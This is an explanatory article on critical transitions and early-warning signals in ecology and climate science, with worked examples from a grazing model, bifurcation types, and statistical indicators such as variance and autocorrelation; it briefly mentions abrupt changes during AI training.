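# Critical transitions and early-warning signals in ecology, climate science and AI training

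## How gradual change can cause an abrupt shift

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system into a different state after outside conditions have changed only gradually. Once conditions pass a threshold, called the tipping point, feedbacks inside the system are enough to complete the shift. Ecologists have described such shifts in lakes, coral reefs and dry grasslands, and climate researchers study whether ocean currents, ice sheets and the Amazon forest could undergo them. It is hard to predict from the slow trend beforehand when the shift will come, and the old state can be very hard to restore afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for early-warning signals, which are statistics they can compute from measurements of a system and expect to change before it tips.

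### A lake with two states

Much of this research grew out of work on shallow lakes, which typically average less than three metres deep and where plants can cover most of the bottom. Most of these lakes originally have clear water and plenty of underwater plants. Farms and towns then add nutrients year after year. At first the plants grow thicker, but algae also slowly increase, both in the water and as a film on the leaves, until they block so much light that the plants die back and the lake turns turbid.

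Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, attributes the abrupt shift to feedbacks that maintain both the clear and turbid states. Underwater plants keep the mud down, take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, from fish. This clears the water, which lets in the light that plants need. Without plants, waves and fish looking for food stir up the mud, fish eat most of the zooplankton, algae bloom, and hardly any young plants get enough light to establish themselves. Because plants reduce turbidity and turbidity reduces plants, the two effects form a positive feedback that reinforces whichever state the lake is in.

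Three assumptions are enough to produce an abrupt shift in a lake: turbidity rises with nutrients, plants lower it, and plants disappear above some critical turbidity. At low nutrient levels, even a lake without plants is clear enough for them to return, so only the clear state lasts. At very high levels, even a lake with plants is too turbid for them to survive, so only the turbid state lasts. At levels in between, either state can persist, depending on the lake's past. Slow enrichment makes a clear lake slightly more turbid each year until it reaches the critical turbidity. The plants then disappear and no longer clear the water, so turbidity rises far more than the last addition of nutrients could have raised it alone.

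Feedback alone does not guarantee two stable conditions. In a deep lake, plants grow only along the rim and change the water too little to create a second one. Scheffer also models the lake with a single equation, in which algae increase with nutrients flowing in and nutrients recycled inside the lake, and decline at a rate proportional to their amount. Two stable conditions can exist only if, at some amount of algae, recycling rises faster than losses as algae increase. If recycling never rises that fast, the lake has only one stable condition for each level of inflow, even with feedback.

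### The ball and the valleys

The state variable is the quantity that researchers follow, such as the amount of algae in the lake. The control parameter, or driver, is the outside condition that changes gradually, such as the inflow of nutrients. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, stress that a driver must either be unaffected by the system or change much more slowly than the system does. Only the relative speed matters, so the collapse of the Sahara's vegetation between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago was quick even if it took a century, because its driver was a much slower change in the Earth's orbit.

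A stable state is a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance. An unstable state is also a point of balance, but the slightest push away from it grows. The usual picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position stands for the state variable, the valley floors are stable states, and the hilltop between two valleys is an unstable one. All the positions from which the ball would roll down to a particular valley floor make up that state's basin of attraction. (The ball has no momentum; it creeps downhill as if through syrup.)

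Ecologists and lake managers need to distinguish two ways the ball can move into another valley. A storm, a fish kill or a dose of herbicide pushes the ball without changing the landscape, whereas a change in the driver reshapes the landscape. As nutrients increase, the valley of the clear state shrinks but its floor barely moves, so the lake looks much the same even though an ever smaller push would tip it. If the valley disappears, the ball rolls away without a push. The value of the driver at which this happens is a bifurcation, the general term for a point where stable states appear, disappear or change stability.

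In practice, gradual change and a sudden disturbance combine to cause the shift, but the disturbance tends to get the blame. On Caribbean reefs, as Scheffer and Carpenter recount, nutrients from changing land use had long favoured algae, but plant-eating fish kept the algae down. Fishing then removed the fish, and a sea urchin took over as the main grazer. The reefs had therefore been growing more vulnerable for years when a disease struck the dense urchin populations and algae quickly overgrew the reefs. None of the research teams that had studied those reefs for decades foresaw the shift.

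Populations in a "stable" state still fluctuate with the weather and the seasons, and in many models they fluctuate even in a constant environment. Scheffer and Carpenter therefore prefer to speak of regimes rather than stable states.

### A pasture that collapses

A pasture makes a better worked example than a lake, because a single short equation captures it. The ecologist Robert May analysed this grazing model in 1977. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, use it with parameter values that give, leaving out random disturbances:

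dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of vegetation, scaled so that the land can carry at most 10, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The first term is growth, which is slow when vegetation is sparse and when it nears that limit. The second term is the rate at which animals eat the vegetation. This rate is low when vegetation is sparse, rises as vegetation thickens, and levels off once the animals are eating as much as they can. The grazing pressure c sets that maximum rate and is the control parameter.

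Vegetation stays constant where growth equals grazing. Apart from bare ground, which is an unstable state in this model, that happens where

c = (1 − x/10)(1 + x²)/x

Solving for x at several values of c gives the following states.

| Grazing pressure c | Vegetated state (stable) | Dividing point (unstable) | Overgrazed state (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | none | none |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
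| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.42 |

As c rises from 1 to 2.6, the vegetated state declines smoothly from 8.89 to 5.00, while the dividing point climbs towards it. At c = 2, a drought would have to cut the vegetation from 7.32 to below 2.00 before grazing outpaced regrowth and the pasture slid into the overgrazed state. At c = 2.5, a cut from 5.84 to 3.6 is enough. The vegetated state and the dividing point meet at the largest value of c that the formula above allows for a well-vegetated pasture. Setting the derivative of c with respect to x to zero gives x³ − 5x² + 5 = 0, whose relevant root is x ≈ 4.78, where c ≈ 2.604. Above that value of c, the vegetated state and the dividing point no longer exist. Raising grazing pressure from 2.6 to just past 2.604, an increase of less than 0.2%, therefore reduces the vegetation by roughly nine tenths,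 to about 0.44.

Mathematicians call this meeting of a stable and an unstable state a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. In the landscape picture, the hilltop moves towards the valley floor until the two merge into a slope. For a model with one state variable, the landscape's height V can be calculated from the model's equation using dx/dt = −dV/dx, so the slope at each point gives the ball's speed. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that a system with many interacting variables usually has no such function, and theorists then use a more general substitute, the quasi-potential.

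Dakos and colleagues also ran the model forward in time. They raised c evenly from 1 to 2.6771 over 1,000 time steps and added a little random variation. The pasture collapsed at about step 970, shortly after c passed 2.604 near step 957. The collapse was delayed because the slope is still gentle just beyond the fold, so the system can linger for a while near its former equilibrium. Lowering c slightly after the collapse would not bring the vegetation back, since the overgrazed state is also stable at slightly lower values of c.

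### Abrupt shifts of other kinds

A jump in a record is weak evidence of a critical transition. Scheffer and Carpenter give two other possible explanations for such a jump. The driver may have changed suddenly, as when a sudden change in temperature produces a sudden change in plankton. Or the system may respond very steeply over a narrow range of conditions without having two stable states.

The grazing model can also produce that steep response. If the land can carry only half as much vegetation, so that 5 replaces 10 in the equation, the fold disappears. Vegetation still drops sharply, from 2.5 to 1.0 as c rises from 1.45 to 1.60, but each value of c now has exactly one stable state, so returning c to 1.45 restores the vegetation to 2.5. If the measurements were noisy, an observer who saw only the drop could easily mistake it for a collapse. The same kind of ecosystem can respond either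 way. For example, a lake's depth affects whether its turbidity rises smoothly with nutrients or jumps.

Statistical tests can help a little in detecting alternative stable states. A system speeds up as it moves away from an unstable equilibrium, and analysts can look for that acceleration, but the available tests need long records with many shifts. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that field data can only hint at alternative stable states and that a sound diagnosis also needs experiments and models.

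Capon et al. (2015) reviewed 135 freshwater ecosystem papers whose titles or keywords mentioned sudden or non-linear change. Although this selection favoured papers likely to report shifts between alternative stable states, they found little empirical evidence of such shifts. Some shallow lakes in temperate climates were among the exceptions, so the lake is one of the best-supported cases in ecology rather than a typical one.

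### From Stommel's vessels to warning signals

The idea entered oceanography before it took hold in ecology. Stommel (1961), in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow*, imagined two stirred vessels of water, one in warm, salty surroundings and the other in cold, fresh surroundings. An overflow connects them at the top and a thin tube connects them at the bottom. Heat makes water less dense, salt makes it denser, and heat passes through the vessel walls faster than salt. If the flow between the vessels is fast, the water has no time to take up much salt, so the cold water is denser and flows through the tube towards the warm vessel. If the flow is slow, salt builds up until the water in the warm vessel is denser, and the current in the tube reverses.

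Stommel found that both flows were stable for the same parameters, with a third, unstable flow between them. A slight increase in a parameter that grows with the tube's resistance made the temperature-driven flow vanish, and the circulation jumped to the reversed flow. It stayed there even after the parameter returned to its old value. Stommel wondered whether the ocean might do something similar. Marotzke (2026), in *Stommel's 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability*, finds no scientific precedent for the paper and says its influence grew very slowly at first. Stommel's paper now underlies much of the research on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the current system that carries warm water north in the Atlantic.

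Ecologists had mostly studied how populations behave near an equilibrium until Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, asked how large a disturbance populations could absorb before leaving their "domain of attraction", the basin in the ball picture. One of his examples was a small crater lake in Italy that had stayed unproductive while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. The lake then changed suddenly, apparently because the building of a Roman road, the Via Cassia, around 171 BC had subtly altered the flow of water. Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of grazing systems*, analysed the stability of pastures, and May (1977) treated grazing, insect pests and parasitic disease together as systems with several stable states.

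None of this work showed how to detect an approaching threshold. The idea for that came from physics, where researchers had found that magnets respond more and more slowly near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, credit Wissel with applying the idea in 1984 to systems like the pasture, which take longer and longer to recover from a small disturbance as they near a bifurcation. In 2009, Scheffer and nine co-authors explained what this meant for monitoring in a widely read review. If recovery slows, variance and autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive measurements) should rise, and both can be measured without knowing the equations.

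### Three routes to tipping, and a question about AI

The pasture tips because its stable state disappears, but a system can also leave a state that still exists. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, distinguish three routes:

- In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow change in the driver removes the stable state or makes it unstable.
- In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving stable state.
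- In noise-induced tipping, chance fluctuations carry the system over the hilltop while its valley is still there.

Hastings and colleagues list seven mechanisms, several of them variants of these three, and add that real cases usually mix them. The mechanism matters for early warnings because the argument that slowing recovery signals a coming shift applies to the bifurcation route.

Abrupt changes also occur in artificial intelligence. During training, a model can quickly acquire an ability after a long period without visible progress, or its error can suddenly jump. A skill that small models lack can also appear in a larger model of the same series. Some researchers ask whether signals like those from lakes and pastures could help predict such changes. That depends in part on whether a stable state disappears, as in the pasture with a capacity of 10, or the response is only steep, as in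 the pasture with a capacity of 5.

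## Which kinds of bifurcation give warning

The recovery rate, k, measures the slowing that Wissel described in systems like the pasture. After a small disturbance, the vegetation's distance from its stable state shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time. In a model with one state variable, k is the negative of the slope of dx/dt at the stable state. For the grazing equation with a capacity of 10, k is 0.78 at c = 1, 0.47 at c = 2, 0.19 at c = 2.5 and 0.038 at c = 2.6, where c is the grazing pressure. The vegetation therefore regrows half of a small loss in 1.5 units of time at c = 2 but takes 18 units at c = 2.6. Researchers call this fall of k towards zero critical slowing down.

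Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) note in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that most of the theory of early warnings concerns folds like the pasture's. But k also falls to zero at other bifurcations, some of them harmless. Mathematicians compare bifurcations using normal forms, the simplest equations that reproduce each type. In a normal form, the driver is a single number μ that is zero at the threshold, so the size of μ is the remaining distance to it.

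### Folds

The normal form of the fold is

dx/dt = μ − x²

While μ is positive, there is a stable state at x = √μ and an unstable one at x = −√μ. They meet at μ = 0. Below that, x falls without limit or, in a real system, until it reaches another stable state. The slope of μ − x² at the stable state is −2√μ, so k = 2√μ. When the distance to the threshold shrinks a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, k falls only tenfold, from 2 to 0.2. Halfway to the threshold, k has lost only 29% of its initial value, so most of the slowing happens in the second half of the approach.

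The pasture follows this square-root law closely. Raising c from 2.5 to 2.6 cuts the distance to the threshold from 0.104 to 0.0044, a factor of 24, and cuts k by a factor of five, which is about the square root of 24. Forecasting the collapse with a straight line through the values of k at c = 2 and c = 2.5 puts it at c = 2.84, well past the actual threshold of 2.604. Near a fold, k² falls along a straight line, and a line through k² at the same two points reaches zero at 2.60. But an analyst has to know beforehand that a fold is coming to choose k² over k.

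Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) note in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* that changes in the state itself are easy to miss before a fold. In the pasture, vegetation falls by 44% as c rises from 1 to 2.6, while k falls by 95%.

The standard climate example is the Atlantic circulation. In the model studied in *Bifurcation analysis of a North Atlantic Ocean box model* (2023), adding fresh water weakens the circulation until it reaches a fold, where sinking stops at both deep-water sites. It is less clear how many other parts of the climate have folds. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) reviews nine candidates for tipping that Timothy Lenton and co-authors listed in 2008. It identifies a fold only for the Atlantic circulation, a bifurcation of unspecified type for the Greenland ice sheet, a possible bifurcation for six others,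 and probably none for the dieback of northern forests.

The value of k is a poor guide to the risk of noise-induced tipping before the fold. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) shows that, for a fold with one variable, the height of the hill between the valleys shrinks in proportion to μ^(3/2). Cutting the distance to the fold by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the hill's height by a factor of 1,000, but k by a factor of only 10.

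### Transcritical bifurcations

The normal form of the transcritical bifurcation is

dx/dt = μx − x²

The transcritical bifurcation has two equilibrium states, x = 0 and x = μ. When μ is positive, x = μ is stable and x = 0 is unstable. The two states meet at the threshold, μ = 0, and swap stability, so x = 0 is stable when μ is negative. On either side, the recovery rate k equals |μ|, so reducing the distance to the threshold a hundredfold also reduces k a hundredfold.

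A pasture behaves like this if its animals go on eating in proportion to the vegetation, however thick or sparse it is:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − cx

The stable amount of vegetation is then 10(1 − c), and k = 1 − c. At c = 0.9 the vegetation is down to 1.0 and k to 0.1; at c = 0.99 they are 0.1 and 0.01. At c = 1 the vegetation reaches zero without a jump, and if any is left when grazing eases, it grows back along the same path. An observer hardly needs k in this case, because the vegetation shrinks in proportion to it. In some models of honeybee colonies, including those that Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, the colony declines to zero in the same way as more foragers die.

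Ecologists often see this bifurcation because an extinct population stays extinct whatever the grazing pressure, so the state x = 0 always exists. Without such a permanent state, the bifurcation disappears. For example, if seed blowing in from outside adds just 0.01 to the pasture's growth rate, k falls only to 0.063 near c = 1 and then rises again.

Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, counts the transcritical bifurcation as a critical transition, while Kéfi and colleagues class it as non-catastrophic. The equation explains the difference. At μ = 0, a push to a negative x sends the system towards minus infinity, but this cannot happen in the pasture because vegetation cannot be negative. If −x² is changed to +x², x can instead grow without limit on the positive side. A pest that follows this equation dies out whenever its numbers are below |μ|. That critical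 number shrinks to zero at the threshold, after which even a few arrivals start an outbreak.

### Pitchfork bifurcations

The pitchfork occurs in systems with a symmetry. Its normal form is

dx/dt = μx − x³

Here the system approaches the threshold from negative μ, where x = 0 is the only stable state and k = |μ|. Once μ is positive, x = 0 is unstable and there are two new stable states, x = √μ and x = −√μ, which move apart as μ grows. Similarly, a ruler pressed from both ends stays straight up to a certain load and then bows to one side or the other.

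*The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) gives the example of an idealised ocean that is the same in both hemispheres. Water can sink at both cold poles and rise near the equator, forming two mirror-image cells. Here x measures how unequal the cells are. When heating and freshening at the surface exceed a critical strength, the equal state becomes unstable and either cell can start to dominate. *Most Likely Noise-Induced Overturning Circulation Collapse in a 2D Boussinesq Fluid Model* (2024) describes the feedback. If one cell becomes slightly stronger, water sinks more strongly at its pole, which makes the cell grow further until it is the only one left.

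The average of x shows no trend before the threshold, but imbalances take longer and longer to even out. However, exact symmetry is rare in nature, and Kéfi and colleagues call the pitchfork very uncommon in ecology. If the system has a slight built-in bias toward one side, the state on that side develops smoothly, k stays above zero, and the other state appears separately through a fold.

### Hopf bifurcations and the sampling trap

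Some systems overshoot as they recover, oscillating around the stable state with frequency ω while the oscillations shrink at rate k. At a Hopf bifurcation, k reaches zero but ω does not, so the oscillations no longer die out and a lasting cycle replaces the stable state. The full equations need two variables, but the oscillations' amplitude r follows the pitchfork's equation, dr/dt = μr − r³, so k = |μ| before the threshold and the cycle has amplitude √μ beyond it.

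The classic case is a consumer and its food, such as zooplankton and algae. In the model that Kéfi and colleagues use, the driver is the amount of food the environment could support without consumers. Calculated from their equations, k is 0.047 when that capacity is 2 and 0.006 when it is 2.5. It reaches zero at 2.6, and beyond that point both populations cycle. The equilibrium amount of food stays at exactly 1 until then, because consumers eat all the extra production. The average amount of food would therefore give no warning, but its fluctuations would show swings, each lasting roughly 50 units of time, that fade more and more slowly as the capacity nears 2.6.

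In systems without a special symmetry or permanent state, a single driver typically produces only two kinds of bifurcation, the fold and the Hopf. Yet *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) finds very few studies of warnings before a Hopf bifurcation. This gap matters because the most popular indicator can change in the wrong direction before a Hopf bifurcation.

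Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, derive the autocorrelation between measurements taken a time Δt apart. Before a fold it is e^(−kΔt), which rises towards 1 as k falls. Before a Hopf bifurcation it is

e^(−kΔt) · cos(ωΔt)

The cosine depends on how the sampling interval compares with the period of the swings. Suppose the period is 20 days and k falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per day:

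| Days between measurements | Lag-1 autocorrelation at k = 0.1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation at k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.37 | −0.90 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The same loss of stability makes autocorrelation rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the time between the measurements being compared. When they are ten days apart, each peak is compared with the following trough, so the correlation is negative and becomes more negative as the swings last longer. Bury and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies reported both rising and falling autocorrelation before cycles began.

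They also looked at data from a laboratory tank in which tiny animals called rotifers fed on algae. The system crossed two Hopf bifurcations as the flow of water through the tank changed. Autocorrelation at short and long lags gave no clear warning. But the highest peak in the power spectrum, which splits the fluctuations into their frequencies, grew before both bifurcations. Before one of them, the peak indicated a period of about 19 days, close to that of the cycle that followed.

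Populations that breed once a year can go through a related bifurcation, called a flip or period doubling, in which good and bad years start to alternate. Each yearly count then comes half a cycle after the last, so lag-1 autocorrelation falls towards −1, and an analyst waiting for it to rise would miss the bifurcation. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, can lose stability in the same way.

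### Gentle and abrupt versions of the same bifurcation

The minus sign in front of x³ or r³ makes the pitchfork and the Hopf gentle, because the cubic term pulls the system back as it moves away. Mathematicians call this version supercritical. A plus sign gives the subcritical version:

dx/dt = μx + x³

For negative μ, x = 0 is still stable, but unstable states now lie on both sides of it, at x = ±√|μ|. They move toward x = 0 as μ approaches zero. At the threshold no basin of attraction is left, and the system jumps to some distant state. In a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, an unstable cycle shrinks toward the steady state in the same way, and large oscillations can start suddenly.

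Thompson and Sieber call supercritical bifurcations safe because the system changes continuously and retraces its path when the driver reverses. They call folds and subcritical bifurcations dangerous because both make the system jump, and returning the driver to the threshold does not undo the jump.

Both versions have the same recovery rate. Close to x = 0 the cubic term is negligible whatever its sign, so at μ = −0.01 each has k = 0.01. Rising variance and autocorrelation come from k, so they look the same before a slight wobble and before a collapse. The two versions differ only in how they respond to larger pushes. At μ = −0.01, a displacement of 0.09 at first shrinks at a rate of 0.018 in the supercritical case and 0.002 in the subcritical one, and from 0.11 the subcritical system does not return. Bury and colleagues mention promising methods that infer the type of bifurcation from such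 recoveries, but these require a system that experimenters can control and safely push hard. In a lake or an ocean current, a push large enough to locate the edge of the basin might also move the system past it.

### Warnings without a catastrophe

Kéfi and colleagues wrote their paper because many readers had taken slowing down to be specific to tipping points. They ran the grazing model with three carrying capacities: 10, which gives a fold; 5.2, a steep but continuous decline; and 2, a gradual decline. They added the same random disturbances at every level of grazing and computed the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation from 200 points. Both indicators rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. They also rose before the transcritical and Hopf bifurcations.

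The pasture with a capacity of 5 has no fold, but its recovery also slows sharply. Its recovery rate k falls from 0.54 at c = 1 to a minimum of 0.019 near c = 1.51, then rises back to 0.20 at c = 1.60. At its slowest, it recovers only half as fast as the pasture with a capacity of 10 does at c = 2.6, just short of that pasture's fold. Slow recovery is therefore good evidence that a system has become sensitive to disturbance, but poor evidence that it is about to collapse. Kéfi and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend also looking at the state variable, because a trend toward zero suggests a transcritical bifurcation and damped oscillations suggest a Hopf bifurcation.

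Better statistics can remove some of the false alarms. Variance grows roughly as 1/k, so it should rise at an accelerating rate near a bifurcation, scaling as the distance from the bifurcation to the power −1/2 for a fold and −1 for the other three types. The method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) raises an alarm only when such an accelerating curve fits the variance clearly better than a straight line. In simulations it detected the fold in 99 of 100 runs, the transcritical bifurcation in 96 and the Hopf in all 100, and it raised no alarm in 100 runs of the pasture with a capacity of 2. That pasture is an easy case because its k never falls below half its value without grazing; a capacity of 5 would be much harder. In principle the fitted power could also distinguish folds from the other types, but Masuda found the estimates too variable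 for that with at most 50 levels of the driver and 100 measurements at each. The power can't distinguish a supercritical Hopf from a subcritical one, because it is the same for both.

### Where the link between slowing and signal fails

In a system with many variables, usually only one combination of them slows down. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) used fairly simple ecological models to show that the common indicators can fail to give warning before a catastrophic collapse if the measured variable barely reflects that combination. They conclude that predicting whether a warning will come requires knowing the mathematical structure of the bifurcation, which ecologists often learn only after the collapse.

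Early-warning signals can also appear when no bifurcation is near. Chekroun and Lucarini give an example with two variables in which every recovery rate stays constant. As the coupling between the variables strengthens, disturbances grow for a while before they die away. Variance rises a thousandfold and lag-1 autocorrelation reaches 0.9997.

Some bifurcations involve no slowing of recovery. In a homoclinic bifurcation, for example, a cycle grows until it reaches an unstable state and vanishes. According to *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, the warning sign is a falling frequency, with each round of the cycle taking longer than the last.

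The table gives the signals to expect when disturbances are small, the driver changes slowly and the measured variable takes part in the slowing.

| Type | Change at the threshold | If the driver turns back | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Abrupt jump | Old state returns only well past the threshold, if at all | k falls as the square root of the distance; variance and autocorrelation rise, mostly late; the average changes little |
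| Transcritical, for a quantity that cannot be negative | Gradual decline to zero | Retraces its path if a remnant survives | k falls in proportion to the distance; the quantity itself heads for zero |
| Supercritical pitchfork | Continuous move to one side | Retraces its path | k falls in proportion to the distance; imbalances last longer |
| Subcritical pitchfork | Abrupt jump | Old state does not return at the threshold | Same as the supercritical pitchfork |
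| Supercritical Hopf | Small cycle that grows | Retraces its path | Damping falls in proportion to the distance; variance rises; autocorrelation rises or falls with the sampling interval |
| Subcritical Hopf | Abrupt jump, often to a large cycle | Old state does not return at the threshold | Same as the supercritical Hopf |
| Steep response without a bifurcation | Fast but continuous | Retraces its path | k falls to a minimum above zero; variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall back |

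## From slow recovery to measurable warning signals

Observers can seldom time the recovery of a lake or a pasture directly, because dry weeks, storms and outbreaks of disease keep disturbing it. When recovery is slow, each disturbance arrives before the effects of earlier ones have faded. These effects accumulate, so the state of the system varies more widely and changes more slowly.

### Variance and autocorrelation

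Let y be the system's distance from its stable state. As long as y is small, it obeys

dy = −k·y dt + σ dW

The first term pulls y back towards zero at the recovery rate k. The second term adds random disturbances. At each instant, dW is a new random number with mean zero and variance dt, and σ sets the strength of the disturbances. Statisticians call this white noise, meaning that no disturbance depends on an earlier one.

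The variance is the average of y². During a short time dt, the pull lowers that average by 2k dt times its current value, and the disturbances raise it by σ² dt. It stops changing when the two amounts are equal, which gives

variance = σ²/(2k)

For the autocorrelation, compare y now with y a time Δt later. Without disturbances, y would shrink to y·e^(−kΔt). The disturbances that arrive in the meantime scatter the later value, but they have no connection with the earlier one. The correlation between the two measurements is therefore

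autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt)

As k falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. (A real system tips before its variance becomes infinite, since the equation holds only for small y.) For the pasture with a capacity of 10, with constant σ and one measurement per unit of time, the formulas give:

| Grazing pressure c | Recovery rate k | Variance relative to c = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
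|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
| 2.6 | 0.038 | 20 | 0.96 |

The variance depends on σ but the autocorrelation does not, and this difference matters even in simulations. In the simulated pasture that Dakos and colleagues used for their 2012 methods guide, disturbances are proportional to the vegetation, so they weaken as the pasture thins. With that noise in the formula, the variance rises only 1.8-fold between c = 1 and c = 2.5, instead of fourfold, while the autocorrelation still rises from 0.46 to 0.83.

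### Estimating the trend from a record

An analyst with a real record knows neither k nor σ, and the average usually drifts as well. The usual procedure, which Dakos and colleagues worked through on their simulated collapse, has five steps:

1. Cut the record off before the shift. They kept the first 970 time steps.
2. Remove the trend. They drew a smooth curve through the data, using a bell-shaped moving average with a bandwidth of 10% of the record, and kept the differences from that curve.
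3. Slide a window along the differences. They computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the first 485 points, moved the window by one step and repeated this until the end.
4. Measure the trend in the results with Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of windows and subtracts the share in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher, so 1 means an unbroken rise and 0 no trend. The autocorrelation scored 0.944, which means that the later window had the higher value in 97% of pairs.
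5. Compare the score with chance. They fitted a statistical model with unchanging properties to the differences, generated 1,000 artificial series from it (surrogates) and computed tau for each. The probability of such a strong trend was at most 0.001 for the autocorrelation and 0.073 for the standard deviation.

The weaker result for the standard deviation is about what one would expect when the disturbances shrink with the vegetation.

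Every step involves a choice that can change the result. The cut-off in step 1 relied on hindsight. Grazing had passed the fold at about time step 957, so the last 13 points came from a pasture that no longer had a stable vegetated state. Someone watching in real time would have needed the alarm earlier.

In step 2, a curve that is too stiff leaves part of the trend in the data, which alone raises both indicators. A curve that is too flexible follows the fluctuations and removes them. Dakos and colleagues found that, with the narrowest bandwidths, the standard deviation fell as the collapse approached. The risk of removing fluctuations grows near a threshold because their typical duration, 1/k, increases from 1.3 units of time at c = 1 to 26 at c = 2.6. A filter may therefore remove the late fluctuations even if it leaves the early ones in the data.

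Windows need to be long enough for a decent estimate. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise at least 30 to 50 observations per window, which is a bare minimum. By the standard formula for sampling error, 50 points give an autocorrelation of 0.46 ± 0.13 at c = 1 and 0.62 ± 0.11 at c = 2, so one window at each value would hardly be enough to distinguish them. Longer windows give steadier estimates but average over more of the approach to the transition. The last window of 485 points, for example, covers grazing pressures from about 1.8 to 2.6.

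The variance also becomes harder to estimate near the threshold, because successive measurements become more alike and each adds less information. Fifty points estimate the variance about as precisely as 33 independent ones at c = 1, but only as precisely as about two at c = 2.6. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) likewise found that the uncertainty of their own indicators became large as the simulated ecosystem approached its transition.

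The time between measurements matters as much as their number. If someone measures the pasture only every ten units of time, the autocorrelation is almost zero at c = 1 and only 0.15 at c = 2.5, then reaches 0.68 at c = 2.6. Dakos and colleagues note that many monitoring programmes space their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which is sensible for most statistics but removes the signal here.

Kendall's tau also has problems. Neighbouring windows of 485 points share 484 of them, so the indicator drifts smoothly and can climb for a long time by chance. Standard significance tests assume independent values, so the surrogates are needed instead. Masuda adds that no particular value of tau marks an approaching bifurcation, that slowly strengthening noise can push tau close to 1, and that tau does not estimate how far away the bifurcation is. The surrogates do not solve the problem of growing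 noise, because they come from a model whose parameters stay constant. A higher tau than the surrogates produce shows that some property of the record changed, but that property need not be k.

Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, found that common ways of subtracting seasonal cycles before estimating the recovery rate can substantially bias the estimate. They instead fit the rate of change between measurements as a straight-line function of the current state plus a set of seasonal waves. The slope with respect to the state then estimates −k. On simulated data with known properties, this method came closest to the result for the same system without seasons. The method assumes that measurement error is much smaller than the disturbances.

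Subtracting a seasonal average makes even less sense if the system jumps between two states within every cycle. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, modelled such a system and tried to predict the point where the jumps stop. Until just before that point, disturbances died away almost completely within a single cycle, so comparing one cycle with the next was useless. The variance and autocorrelation between jumps gave some warning, but the timing of the jumps within the cycle gave the strongest.

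### Other traces of slow recovery

Slow recovery also changes the power spectrum. For the equation above, the power at frequency ω is proportional to σ²/(k² + ω²). As c increases from 1 to 2.5, the power rises about sixteenfold at the lowest frequencies but by only 6% at ω = 3. Researchers call this spectral reddening, since red is the low-frequency end of visible light. Reddening and the change in autocorrelation both result from the fall in k, so the spectrum describes the slowing more fully but adds little independent evidence of it.

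Skewness measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. Near a fold, the valley slopes more gently on the side of the unstable state, so the system spends more time there and the distribution develops a tail on that side. In the pasture, the tail points towards low vegetation, so skewness should fall. In a lake filling with algae, it should rise. Skewness fell in the simulation by Dakos and colleagues, but irregularly, and the trend was not significant.

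Spatial signals use a snapshot of many places instead of a long record. If neighbouring patches influence one another, slow recovery lets disturbances spread further before they fade, so neighbours become more alike and differences across the whole area grow. These signals work best when all the patches would be the same without disturbances. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, Masuda (2026) shows that the variance across a network is the sum of lasting differences between places and random fluctuations around them. Only the fluctuations are certain to reflect the slowing. In a pasture with wet and dry plots, for instance, the lasting differences could shrink as grazing increases, hiding the growth in fluctuations. Subtracting each place's earlier level makes variance a better signal, but it can help or hurt spatial skewness and Moran's I, a common measure of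 similarity between neighbours, depending on the network.

The most direct way to measure k is to push the system slightly and time its return. This works however strong the background noise is. But Dakos and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that the test needs a well-defined disturbance and a known equilibrium, and field researchers often have neither.

### When the disturbances change

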